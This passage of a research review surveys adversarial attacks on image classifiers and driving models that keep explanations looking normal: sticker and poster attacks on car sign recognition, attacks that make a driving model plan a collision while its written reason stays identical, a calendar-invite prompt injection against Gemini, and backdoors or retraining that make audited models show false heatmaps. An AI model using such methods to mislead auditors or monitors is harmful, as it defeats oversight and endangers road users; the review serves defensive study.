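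An investigator can't rely on ordinary patches to show up in the heatmap either. In a test with one reusable patch per false label, the ordinary patch for "bus" worked on 92.6% of images but received 0.0% of the heatmap, although nobody had tried to hide it. The one for "plant" received 1.1%. These are exceptions, since the share was above 75% for most of the 20 labels, but they show that a clean heatmap doesn't prove an image has no patch.

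Subramanya and colleagues argue that Grad-CAM fails to show the true cause of the false label, which must lie inside the patch because nothing else changed. This is mostly convincing, but each position in a deep network's last grids draws on a large part of the image, so a patch can change the response some distance away. Grad-CAM may then correctly show where the response occurred, but an investigator who wants to know what to remove from the roadside still gets the wrong answer.

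The researchers had full access to the classifiers and pasted the patches into image files instead of printing and photographing them. Their classifiers gave one label to a whole picture, whereas a driving system usually has to find each sign before it can classify it, so a patch on a board several metres from the sign might have much less influence.

### Changing one category and leaving the rest

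An attacker could also try to make a classifier fail on stop signs only. *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) presents such an attack, SingleADV. It computes one faint pattern that an attacker can add to any image. The pattern is meant to make the classifier label one category as another, such as dogs as geese, while tractors and wolves keep their labels and all the heatmaps highlight roughly the same areas as before.

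The researchers tested three pairs of ImageNet categories (panda to cat, dog to goose, cup to wolf), none of them road signs, on four classifiers with three explainers. The average fooling ratio, the share of images from the chosen category that received the false label, was 0.74, with a range of 0.60 to 0.87 across combinations. When the attack succeeded, the classifier's average confidence in the false label was 0.78. Average overlap (IoU) with the original heatmaps was above 0.6 for class activation maps and input gradients, and lower for the masking explainer.

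Selectivity matters because developers often judge a classifier by its accuracy on a large mixed test. For example, a test might contain 1,000 sign images, including 20 of stop signs, and a classifier might label 98% of the images correctly. If someone has placed the pattern in the camera software and it affects only stop signs, about 15 more images receive the wrong label. Accuracy falls to roughly 96.5%, a drop that an engineer might attribute to the weather. A breakdown by category would reveal the problem immediately, but the heatmaps would not, since they still centre on the signs.

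However, SingleADV is much less selective than its name suggests. On average, 33% of the images from other categories also received a wrong label, compared with 41.5% for an earlier attack. In the imaginary test, errors at that rate would reduce accuracy to about 66%, a drop engineers would notice. Part of the 33% may be ordinary error, because these classifiers mislabel between 22% and 29% of ImageNet photographs without any attack. The paper calls the effect on other categories minimal in one place, but these results better fit its description of the effect as a limitation elsewhere.

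The researchers also tried the attack on the model inside a scene-recognition app from Google Play. They trained two substitute models on its answers, computed a pattern from each, and tested both patterns on the app's model. One pattern produced the false label on about 30% of 30 test images, and the other on about 50%. The app shows no heatmaps, so they could test only the label. Nobody has shown that such a pattern would work on a car's camera.

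### Distance, angle and light

A printed pattern looks small from 30 metres and large from five, looks narrower when the car approaches at an angle, and loses colour after dark. Attackers allow for these changes by optimising the pattern over many simulated views, but they can't simulate every viewing condition.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed recent measurements in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to make posters that look like street art or a logo to people but that a classifier identifies as a road sign. This is called an appearing attack because the system detects a sign that doesn't exist. They printed the posters at 60 by 60 centimetres and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. The table shows the share of video frames in which their sign detector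 reported the false sign.

| Light | Fake stop sign | Fake 5 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night | 47.8% | 96.6% |

Results also varied between detectors. One older detector reported the fake stop sign in every frame within ten metres but in only 17% of frames between 25 and 30 metres. Another reported it in every frame at all distances.

The posters were less convincing to people. Of 121 participants, 21% thought the picture showed a real sign, and only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life. Many drivers might therefore find such a poster odd, even if they would not suspect an attack on a car.

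Some sign studies still rely on edited pictures. In *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Etim (2025) added computer-generated snow to five Street View pictures of signs but did not test real snow. Nearly every combination of sign and snow patch misled a classifier, which labelled a stop sign as a yield sign or a speed limit. The idea is still relevant to the crash review because real snow would sit on the sign, which the heatmap should highlight anyway, and could melt before the investigator arrived.

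None of these tests measured a heatmap. Researchers have shown that patches in image files can evade heatmaps and that printed patterns can fool sign recognition outdoors, but apparently no one has shown a printed pattern that does both outdoors. This is probably harder because the attacker must also control the heatmap at every distance and angle.

### What happened with production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. For years after, researchers tested their attacks mainly on academic models or on a single car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four production car models from 2023 and 2024. (This is not the Wang who developed the heartbeat attack.) They presented the study at the Network and Distributed System Security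 Symposium in February 2025.

The researchers reproduced three published hiding attacks, which use stickers to stop a system from detecting a real sign. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the stickers on two public models and hoped the stickers would also work on the cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits; one car recognised both. The researchers tested each of the five combinations of car and sign with six stickers, for a total of 30 tests. They drove past each sign three times, at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park.

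The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 tests and succeeded every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between models. One of the two successful attacks had a success rate below 20% in its own paper, so academic results can understate the risk for a particular car as well as overstate it.

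The researchers then found that three of the four cars store the signs they detect. They showed a car a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and drove past the spot. The car still displayed the sign, and cleared it from memory only after passing the spot. Ordinary tracking software holds a detection for about three seconds.

Memory makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. Divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let $x$ be the chance that the attack works in any one stretch. Someone hiding a sign has to succeed in all of them, while someone faking a sign has to succeed only once:

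$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m \qquad\qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

If $x$ is 0.5 and there are five stretches, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking succeeds 97% of the time. Averaging over all the frames would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues applied a fuller version of these formulas to measurements of printed stop signs. One attack hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames at five to ten metres. On average it hid the sign in 56.8% of frames, but its estimated success rate against a system with memory was 6.6%. For another method, which has one version for hiding signs and one for faking them, they estimated success rates of 12% for hiding and 64% for faking on models the attacker hadn't seen.

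The formulas treat success in one stretch as independent of success in the next, which is doubtful because the print, the light and the classifier stay the same throughout the approach. If success in one stretch makes success in the next more likely, hiding is easier than the formulas imply and faking is harder.

Memory also doesn't explain the results on the cars very well. Every attack failed on the only car without a memory, and the one car that was vulnerable to any attack had a memory. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor, and the evidence supports little more than that. Another possible explanation is that the cars' models differ too much from the public ones for the attacks to work.

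No test of this kind on production cars seems to have followed in 2026. The closest successor is the 2025 poster study, in which Ma and colleagues drove two production cars past posters imitating a 5 km/h limit and a children-crossing sign, ten times per scenario, on a sunny afternoon. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of the runs. This fits the prediction that faking a sign is easier, but the cars, signs and methods all differ from those in the NDSS study, so the gap between 6.67% and 97% can't be attributed to memory alone. In both studies the researchers watched the display and did not test whether the cars would brake. In a simulator, a fake stop sign made a driving system stop in all ten runs.

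Before a crash, the car may have been acting on a sign it had stored in memory half a minute earlier. In that case, the heatmap for the last image before the crash would not explain the decision under investigation. The crash investigator would need the image that first produced the label, and the log may not contain it.

### Maps and other sensors

One possible defence against all these attacks is to check the camera's readings against a map. If the map records a stop sign at a junction, the car could slow down even when stickers hide the sign. The map could also show that a 5 km/h limit on a motorway is probably wrong. This protection is weaker where signs change, as at roadworks, or where the map is out of date.

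Lidar and radar measure distance and shape, so they could reveal that a "stop sign" is a flat picture on the back of a lorry. They help less when someone has put a sticker on a real sign, because the sign is still a plate on a post and the printed number is mainly visible to the camera.

These replies are reasonable for a driverless car that combines several sources of information, but they apply less clearly to sign recognition in ordinary cars. Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands with this feature and, for 12 of them, found no mention of any source other than the camera, though manuals may leave things out. Maps can't explain why the attacks on the car park roof failed, because no map would have contained the temporary signs there. The study therefore shows how the cameras performed without a map, and a car on a mapped road might resist hiding attacks even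 better.

### Driving models that write down their reasons

Some newer driving systems, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and produce a sentence as well as a planned path. The sentence, such as "Stop to keep distance to the lead vehicle", may come before the plan or alongside it. A supervisor or investigator would find it easier to read than a heatmap, but it is useful as evidence only if it is related to the plan.

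In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this without an attacker. They first selected scenes in which the model's sentence mentioned going left or right, then checked which side the planned path ended on.

| Model and dataset | Path matched the stated direction | Share |
|---|---|---|
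| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

The two versions of Alpamayo, a model from the chip maker Nvidia, did no better than chance. The test may be a little unfair, because the end of a path doesn't always show which manoeuvre the car made. A car that nudges left around a parked lorry and then returns to its lane can end up on either side of where it started.

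The results for stopping are more favourable. In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a separate language model read only Alpamayo-1.5's sentence and predict whether the planned path would come to a halt. It was right for 84.3% of 1,181 video clips. Always guessing "no" would have been right for 75.5%, so the sentences helped, but less than 84.3% alone suggests.

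A driving model's explanation can match its path without having influenced it, because both may depend on the same view of the road. To test for influence, Manalu and colleagues altered the models' explanations and had the models plan again. Contradicting AutoVLA's explanations generally changed its path less than deleting them did. AutoVLA usually goes where its explanation indicates, but apparently not because of what the explanation means. Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Changing the meaning of its explanations moved its path 14% to 19% as much as blanking out all its cameras did.

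Other studies disagree about whether Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning affects its driving. According to *CausalDriveBench* (2026), orders to brake hard, turn or accelerate produced nearly identical paths for the same scene, as long as the model had its camera images or a record of the car's recent movement. But VLADriveBench, a simulator study cited in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), found that the model's reasoning does shape its actions. The results may differ partly because the studies used different tests and partly because they differ on how large an effect counts as influence. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that in some designs the path doesn't explicitly depend on the text. On this evidence, an investigator should treat the model's stated reasoning as a clue to what it planned, not as the cause of the plan.

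### Attacks on the reasons and the path

Several attacks change what these models do and leave evidence in text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading written signs in a vision-language model's view and tested the method on driving tasks and a real robotic vehicle. Anyone at the scene could read such signs. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports that altered text inputs can change both a driving model's reasoning and its path, and that simple text clean-up prevents many of these attacks.

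The attack that Feng and colleagues published in November 2026 comes closest to a combined attack in driving, though the model they attacked, Alpamayo-1.5, produces a planned path instead of a label and a written reason instead of a heatmap. They altered the camera images so that the model planned a different path but gave the same reason, word for word. They counted an attack as successful only if the original plan was free of collisions, the new plan hit another road user, and the written reason was identical.

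| Attack | Scenes with a new collision and an unchanged reason (of 154) |
|---|---|
| Changes the path and ignores the text | 4.55% |
| Also tries to preserve the text | 48.7% |
| Full attack, whole image | 52.6% |
| Full attack, one patch on the road ahead | 35.1% |

The first row resembles the ordinary patch in a heatmap, since the reason changed in about nine clips out of ten. Most of the gap between 4.55% and 52.6%, which the paper emphasises, comes from asking for the text to stay the same. The more elaborate guidance added about six scenes.

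Alpamayo-1.5's planned path can change a lot while its explanation stays the same, because the model reuses sentences across very different driving situations. Across the 1,181 clips, it used only 258 different sentences. The most common one, about keeping distance to the vehicle ahead, appeared in 245 clips with planned paths from 10 to 208 metres long, so it fits both a crawling car and a fast one.

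This was a laboratory attack with white-box access. The researchers changed the images digitally, and even the patch was digital and computed separately for each clip. They compared each plan with recorded traffic instead of letting a car drive. A real car revises its plan continually, so the attack would have to keep working, and a single bad plan might not cause a crash.

The attack also leaves a trace that a good combined attack on a heatmap would not. In the paper's example, the sentence describes a stop, but the planned path continues into the vehicle ahead. Feng and colleagues conclude that monitors must check the planned path, and *Drive the Thoughts* proposes comparing it with the stated reason while the car is driving. But this comparison will raise many false alarms if models contradict themselves as often as Alpamayo-1.5 did in the left-and-right test. An investigator who has only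 the sentence could wrongly suspect the brakes, because the model would appear to have planned a stop that the car didn't make.

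## Connected cameras: one attack for many copies of a device

The internet of things (IoT) consists of everyday devices with a network connection, such as thermostats, door locks and cameras. Many home security cameras contain an image classifier. When something moves, the classifier labels it as a person, a pet or a vehicle, and the owner gets an alert on their phone.

These cameras give an attacker some advantages that a hospital's classifier does not. Cameras of the same version usually run the same model, so a method that works on one may work on thousands. Anyone can buy a camera and study it at home for months. Fixes arrive slowly, because many owners don't install updates and some manufacturers don't issue them. A camera also has a small processor, so the manufacturer may run a small model on the device and a larger one on its servers. If the explanation is produced on the server,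 it may describe a different model from the one that chose the label.

### A home camera tested by a security company

The most detailed test of a real product comes from HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems. In *AI'll Be Watching You*, Tracey, Schulz and colleagues (2024) describe taking full control of three versions of the Wyze Cam, a cheap home camera, and examining its person detector. In January 2024, Wyze updated the V3 Pro to fix one of the flaws the researchers used, but their own camera stayed vulnerable because they hadn't installed the update. The flaw reappeared in the V4, released in March, and Wyze had to fix it again.

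The detector recognises people, vehicles, pets, packages and faces. It alerts the owner to a person only if its confidence is above 0.5. The researchers held printed pictures in front of a person and recorded the result, then blanked out the pictures digitally and ran the detector again.

| In front of the person | Confidence in "person" | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a car | Not detected | Vehicle, 0.87 |
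| Same image, car blanked out | 0.82 | – |
| Picture of a dog | 0.45 | Pet, 0.74 |
| Same image, dog blanked out | 0.81 | – |

The blanked-out area covered as much of the person as the picture did, so the drop in confidence came from the car or dog and not from hiding part of the body. Either picture would have prevented the person alert, though the dog would have done so only barely. But small changes in distance or angle could alter the result, and Tracey and colleagues judged the pictures too unreliable for a realistic attack.

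Controlling the camera's software worked much better. By editing its settings, the researchers suppressed detections and made the camera label a person as a package. SC Media (2024) reported that they had shown how a compromised camera could mistake an intruder for a dog or an object. This result depends on compromising the camera, and an intruder with only a printed picture would run a considerable risk of being detected.

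The study did not test an explanation. The detector outputs a label and a box around the object, not a heatmap. The researchers used ordinary pictures and left computed patterns for a second part. A good heatmap would probably have exposed the car picture by highlighting the poster board.

But if the attack prevents the alert, the owner has nothing to check. Controlling the heatmap helps the attacker only if the camera records a false label and someone reviews it later, such as a security firm investigating why the system logged a pet on the night of a burglary. Even then, the reviewer can see the intruder in the picture.

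### When the server explains a different model

Manufacturers often shrink a model before installing it on a device. Quantisation stores the model's numbers less precisely, for example with 8 bits each instead of 32. Pruning sets the numbers that contribute least to zero. Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, found that quantisation lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet only from 72.1% to 70.1%. The original was right and the quantised version wrong on 1,510 images, while the reverse was true of 925, so quantisation changed whether the model was right on 2,435 images, or 8.1% of the test. Accuracy reflects only the difference between the two counts, which is 585 images, or about 2%.

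Hao and colleagues built an attack that exploits this gap by altering an image so that the device's model mislabels it while the original model on the server still labels it correctly. The table shows how often both happened across three classifiers.

| What the attacker has | Device wrong and server right |
|---|---|
| Both models, device version pruned | 98–100% |
| Both models, device version quantised | 92.3–97% |
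| Only the quantised device model | 71.1–96.2% |
| Neither model | 30.3–77.2% |

The third row best describes an attacker who has bought a camera and extracted its model. This attacker trains a substitute for the server's model to imitate the device's model. In a test on a face-recognition model of the kind a camera or phone might run, an attacker with both models succeeded 98% of the time. These were all laboratory tests on image files.

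The researchers were concerned that an engineer might conclude during debugging that nothing was wrong, because companies usually check suspicious images on the original model, which would label them correctly. Testing every version of the model used on devices would be expensive. Hao and colleagues cite a Facebook estimate that its models ran on more than 2,000 types of chip. Some devices also keep old versions because they rarely connect.

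The attack targets labels but probably affects heatmaps similarly. Suppose the camera labels an intruder as a pet, and the server's model still labels the same image as a person. If the server computes a heatmap for its own label, the heatmap covers the intruder as usual. The log then contains a false label and a normal heatmap, although the attacker did nothing to control the heatmap. If the server instead computes a heatmap for "pet", it shows which pixels would support a label that the server's model didn't choose, so it doesn't explain the camera's decision either.

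The manufacturer could compare the two labels, but ordinary disagreements would outnumber attacks. If 100 of 100,000 images were attacked and the models disagreed on 8.1% of the rest, the manufacturer would have to sort through about 8,100 harmless disagreements to find the attacked images. A detector with five categories would probably disagree with its original less often than a classifier with 1,000 would. A simpler solution is to save the exact model version with each alert and compute the heatmap from that version.

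### One pattern for every frame

The attacks on skin-lesion and X-ray images calculated a separate change for each image, which is impractical for live video because a camera records many frames a second. In *Interpretations Cannot Be Trusted* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2022), altering one photograph took from under five seconds to about twelve minutes, depending on the explainer and the method.

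A universal adversarial perturbation avoids this problem because it is a single faint pattern that changes the label of most images to which an attacker adds it, including images the attacker has never seen. In *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary universal patterns visibly displace heatmaps. They then developed JUAP, which is also designed to keep the heatmaps in place. Unlike the single-category pattern tested on dogs and geese, JUAP is meant to affect every category.

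JUAP trains a generator, a neural network that turns random noise into a pattern. Different noise produces a different pattern, so the attacker can make as many as they like. Training adjusts the generator's parameters $\theta$ to reduce this sum over many images:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \max\{L_{\text{label}},\, \delta\} \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{heatmap}}$$

As in the skin-lesion attack, $\lambda$ balances a label loss against a heatmap loss. This attack adds a floor $\delta$ to the label loss. Once the label loss reaches $\delta$, further mistakes no longer lower the total loss, so training concentrates on the heatmaps. This helps because the label and heatmap aims conflict.

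Ning and colleagues tested JUAP on ImageNet, on chest X-rays of children labelled "pneumonia" or "normal", and on scenes in six categories. With DenseNet-121 and the better of their two generators, JUAP's pattern changed the label of about 77% of the ImageNet photographs, 76% to 84% of the X-rays and about half of the scenes. Ordinary universal patterns changed labels about as often. The table compares the overlap (IoU) between the heatmaps before and after each attack, using the better of two ordinary patterns.

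| Explainer | ImageNet: ordinary | ImageNet: JUAP | X-rays: ordinary | X-rays: JUAP | Scenes: ordinary | Scenes: JUAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Trained masking model | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

JUAP improved the overlap every time, but by only 0.02 to 0.13. Ning and colleagues call the heatmaps perceptually indistinguishable from the originals. That claim is hard to accept for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, where the IoU was only 0.51. The result for the masking model on X-rays is much more convincing.

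They also trained a version to produce one chosen label. It changed 77% of labels, with an IoU of 0.53. The 77% is a fooling ratio, which counts any change of label, so it is unclear how often the chosen label appeared, which matters to an intruder who wants the camera to report a pet.

An attacker would also have to get the pattern into every frame. Someone who controls the camera's software could add it, but could also just edit the settings, as HiddenLayer did. A printed film over the lens would not require access to the software, but the pattern would be out of focus. Ning and colleagues added their patterns to image files instead.

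Later work has made universal patterns transfer better between models. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) train the pattern against changing versions of a model instead of one fixed copy, which could suit a product range whose models differ slightly. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP as a substitute for models the attacker can't access. Both attacks target the label, so neither paper shows whether a transferable pattern can also preserve heatmaps.

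### Attacks that use only the classifier's answers

JUAP needs the internals of both the classifier and the explainer. The 2022 work by Abdukhamidov and colleagues led to an attack that needs neither. The work began with AdvEdge, a white-box attack that uses the same joint objective as the skin-lesion attack but concentrates the changes on the outlines of objects, within the area the heatmap highlights. A stricter version, AdvEdge+, changes only strong outlines. Noise is probably harder to notice along an outline than on a smooth surface.

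On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the two versions succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts, depending on the classifier, the explainer and the method. The 2020 attack succeeded about as often, but the two versions kept the heatmaps closer to the originals. The images usually contained less noise too, except when the method bent the image instead of changing pixel values. *Hardening Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2024), the journal version, extends the tests from two classifiers to four.

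Abdukhamidov and colleagues also reran the 2020 attack with its original code. In their standard test, the classifiers' average confidence in the false label was between 0.50 and 0.93, whereas the original paper reported at least 0.98 throughout. Their newer set of photographs may explain part of the difference, but such figures depend on the set-up.

*Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) presents the black-box version, called QuScore. The attacker first uses AdvEdge to make five altered images that fool a substitute classifier and its explainer, then submits them to the real classifier. If none works, the attacker repeatedly combines and slightly varies them, guided by the scores the classifier returns, until the classifier gives any wrong label. The attacker never queries the real explainer,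 relying instead on the changes remaining in areas that the explainer would have highlighted anyway.

The table shows the results on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A query is one image submitted to the classifier, and the ranges cover different substitutes and explainers.

| Classifier under attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 100% | 158–180 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 189 |
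| DenseNet-169 | 99–100% | 210–232 |
| Inception-V3 | 95% | 363–480 |

*Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, a shorter paper, covers ResNet and DenseNet with CAM and gives the same figures of 189 and 210 queries.

The median was five queries, the same as the number of starting images. So in at least half of the cases, one of the images made for the substitute already fooled the real classifier without any search. A minority of difficult images raised the averages. An attacker with a good substitute may therefore need very few queries.

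Median IoU was above 0.9 with input gradients. With CAM it was above 0.9 on ResNet and DenseNet but varied more on VGG and Inception. These scores are averages over nine thresholds for what counts as "marked", so they aren't directly comparable with those for JUAP.

The classifiers' average confidence in the false labels was also low, at 0.41 to 0.55 on ImageNet. A camera with a confidence threshold of 0.5, which the Wyze Cam uses for people, would discard many of these labels. This would hinder an attacker trying to cause false alarms, but not one trying to hide, who only needs the score for "person" to fall below the threshold.

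### Query limits and differences between cameras

If the classifier runs on a server, the manufacturer can limit the number of queries or look for long runs of nearly identical images. Suppose the server accepts one query every five minutes. An attack that needs 480 queries would take 40 hours, while one that needs five would take 25 minutes. The limit therefore hinders a long search but does little against an attacker whose first few images work.

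No such limit applies to a camera the attacker owns, but getting useful output from it may take work. QuScore needs confidence scores, and the Wyze detector passed only labels and boxes to the rest of the camera's software. Tracey and colleagues took control of the device and recovered the scores from internal logs. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes how someone with physical access could also learn about a model by measuring the hardware while it runs. It also notes that quantisation can cancel an attack by rounding the altered and original images to the same values, but isn't a defence by itself.

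An attack developed on one camera may fail on another. The Wyze V3 and V3 Pro used different software to run their detectors, and the detection models had very different layers. In the QuScore experiments, images that fooled one classifier also fooled another 69% of the time on average (range 48% to 85%). That rate would be high for an attack on thousands of cameras but low for a burglar with only one attempt.

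Identical cameras hang at different heights and in different light. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested printed patches against YOLO, a widely used object detector. A patch that worked when software changed the colours of the picture could fail when the researchers changed the colours in the room. Cameras also compress their video, which can remove an attacker's faint changes to the image. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) found that leading black-box attacks tend to do well on one of three tests (surviving compression, avoiding automatic detection and escaping human notice) at the expense of the other two.

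Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Got My "Invisibility" Patch*, developed patches to hide faces from detectors whose internals the attacker doesn't know. (This is not the Ma who tested the traffic-sign posters.) Professional surveillance systems are harder to fool than a single detector. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a review, notes that such systems usually track people over time and often add thermal cameras in low light. They may still be able to follow an intruder who disappears for one frame.

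Combined attacks also extend to other kinds of sensor data. In heartbeat experiments by Wang and colleagues, the attack changed the label in 94% to 95% of attempts with two explainers that highlight parts of the signal. But the match with the intended explanation varied from 0.42 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. The experiments used recorded signals and did not test an attack on a wearable device.

### Cameras that describe events in words

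Some home cameras now give the owner a sentence instead of a heatmap. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, a "Person seen" notification may later change to "Person rides bike outside". Subscribers can also search their recordings by description and get a summary of the day each evening.

Akella (2025) explains in *Gemini for Home* that a model on the camera selects important frames and sends them to Google's servers with some basic information. A second model on the servers uses this information and the video to produce the description. Google offers the same camera software and a reference hardware design to other manufacturers, starting with Walmart's Onn cameras, so an attack on the shared software could affect several brands.

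The sentence describes the event but doesn't explain why the camera's model chose "person". Using separate models on the camera and the server could protect the owner, because if an attacker fools only the camera, the description may contradict the first alert. However, the description replaces the alert on the owner's phone, so an attacker who fools only the server could replace a correct alert with a false description. The description could also accurately describe the wrong moment if the camera's model selects the wrong frames.

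A false description can have consequences even if nobody reads it. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations* reports that owners can now use events the cameras identify to start smart-home routines. If an owner sets the lights to come on when a particular event occurs, a false description could turn them on by mistake or leave them off when the event happens.

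*CaptionFool* (2026) presents universal attacks on models that write image captions, the closest laboratory work to these cameras. An attacker could also hold up misleading text to the camera, as in the experiments with written signs and driving models. According to the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025), researchers hijacked Google's Gemini assistant through instructions hidden in calendar invitations and emails, and used it to control smart-home devices. Google has since introduced protections. That attack used text, not a camera image, but it shows that manipulated input can lead to physical actions in a home.

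No published work appears to document a combined attack on a connected camera in use, whether its explanations are heatmaps or sentences. HiddenLayer tested a real camera that gave no explanation, and the experiments with JUAP and QuScore tested explanations but did not involve a camera. There also seems to be no count of connected cameras that show heatmaps, so the number of owners or operators who could be exposed is hard to estimate. A convincing demonstration would have to succeed through the lens on several units and record both the alert and the explanation that reached the user.

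## Audited models altered to give false explanations

The attacks described so far change a classifier's input. A supplier, insider or intruder who can change the classifier itself doesn't have to alter every image. The victim is usually someone who uses the explanations to check the model, such as an auditor, a regulator or a hospital deciding whether to buy it.

Researchers have made classifiers give false explanations by retraining them, planting backdoors in them and wrapping them in software that detects an audit. These were all laboratory experiments, and several used tabular data about people instead of images. There seems to be no documented case of a supplier selling a medical classifier with falsified explanations.

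### Retraining a classifier to show harmless heatmaps

*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) describes a hypothetical lazy developer who discovers that a model relies on race and, instead of fixing it, retrains it so that its explanations no longer reveal the problem. The researchers tried this on a model that predicts income from a table of personal data. The original model's explanation gave race and sex high importance. The retrained model was about as accurate, but its explanation hid both.

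Their main tests used images. They took three classifiers already trained on ImageNet and trained them further to reduce this sum:

$$\min_w \;\; L_{\text{label}}(w) \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{heatmap}}(w)$$

The formula resembles the one for the skin-lesion attack, except that the attacker adjusts the model's parameters $w$ instead of the images. The label loss keeps the classifier accurate, while the heatmap loss pulls its heatmaps towards the attacker's target. In one version, Heo and colleagues moved the heatmaps to the edges of the picture. In another, they removed importance from the pixels that had originally mattered most. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM. The researchers measured accuracy on all of ImageNet's validation photographs, which were not used for training, and counted fooled heatmaps on a random 10,000 of them.

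| Classifier | Original accuracy | Heatmap moved to edges: accuracy | Heatmaps fooled | Key pixels hidden: accuracy | Heatmaps fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% | 72.1% | 96.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% | 74.7% | 99.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 98.3% |

The researchers chose their own thresholds for deciding whether a heatmap had been successfully manipulated. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in every case, a drop that a buyer can't notice without having seen the original model.

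They also tried to swap the explanations of two labels, so that in a picture of an elephant and a fire engine, the heatmap for "African elephant" would highlight the fire engine. The swap worked on about 95% of test images with VGG19 and an explainer called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a label's score back through the network one layer at a time. With DenseNet-121, the swap worked on at most 4% of images, whichever explainer they targeted.

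Heo and colleagues tested whether the retrained classifiers had started to rely on different pixels, which would have made the new heatmaps accurate. They deleted pixels in the order of importance given by the old and new heatmaps. The retrained classifier's confidence fell quickly when they followed the old heatmap. Following the new one lowered it less than deleting pixels at random, so the new heatmap was false. An auditor could run the same test with only the classifier's scores, though the breast MRI experiments by Poolpol and colleagues showed how much the results of such tests depend on the way the pixels are deleted.

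Some explainers were harder to manipulate. SmoothGrad averages the gradient heatmaps of many noisy copies of an image. Retraining a model to produce convincing false SmoothGrad heatmaps lowered its accuracy by around 10 percentage points, even when a photograph counted as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses. Retraining also didn't reliably work on explainers it hadn't targeted. When the researchers retrained a model to move Grad-CAM's heatmaps to the edges of the image, the manipulation worked on LRP for less than 6% of images.

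### Backdoors that control the explanation

This kind of retraining affects every image, so anyone who looks at the heatmaps may notice something odd. A backdoor takes effect only when an image contains the attacker's trigger.

An ordinary backdoor changes only the label, and heatmaps are quite good at exposing it because the classifier has learned to respond to the trigger. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, trained backdoors that also control the heatmap. They used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny everyday photographs in ten categories, and a ResNet classifier with 91.9% accuracy. The trigger was a white square with a black border that covered 1.6% of the picture. They then trained the classifier on a mixture of clean and triggered images, with a chosen label and heatmap for each. The results below are for Grad-CAM.

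| Type of backdoor | Label with trigger | Heatmap with trigger | Accuracy without trigger | Result with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling | Unchanged | A square chosen by the attacker | 91.5% | 89.3% still correct |
| Red herring | False | A square chosen by the attacker | 91.7% | 100% get the false label |
| Full disguise | False | The one the original classifier would have shown | 91.2% | 100% get the false label |

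A red square in the heatmap would look suspicious, so the researchers also tried a random-looking pattern, which might lead an analyst to blame the explainer and discard the image. Full disguise is more dangerous for medical images because the heatmap still covers the lesion. It has the same result as the combined attack on skin lesions, but the attacker doesn't have to compute a new change for each patient.

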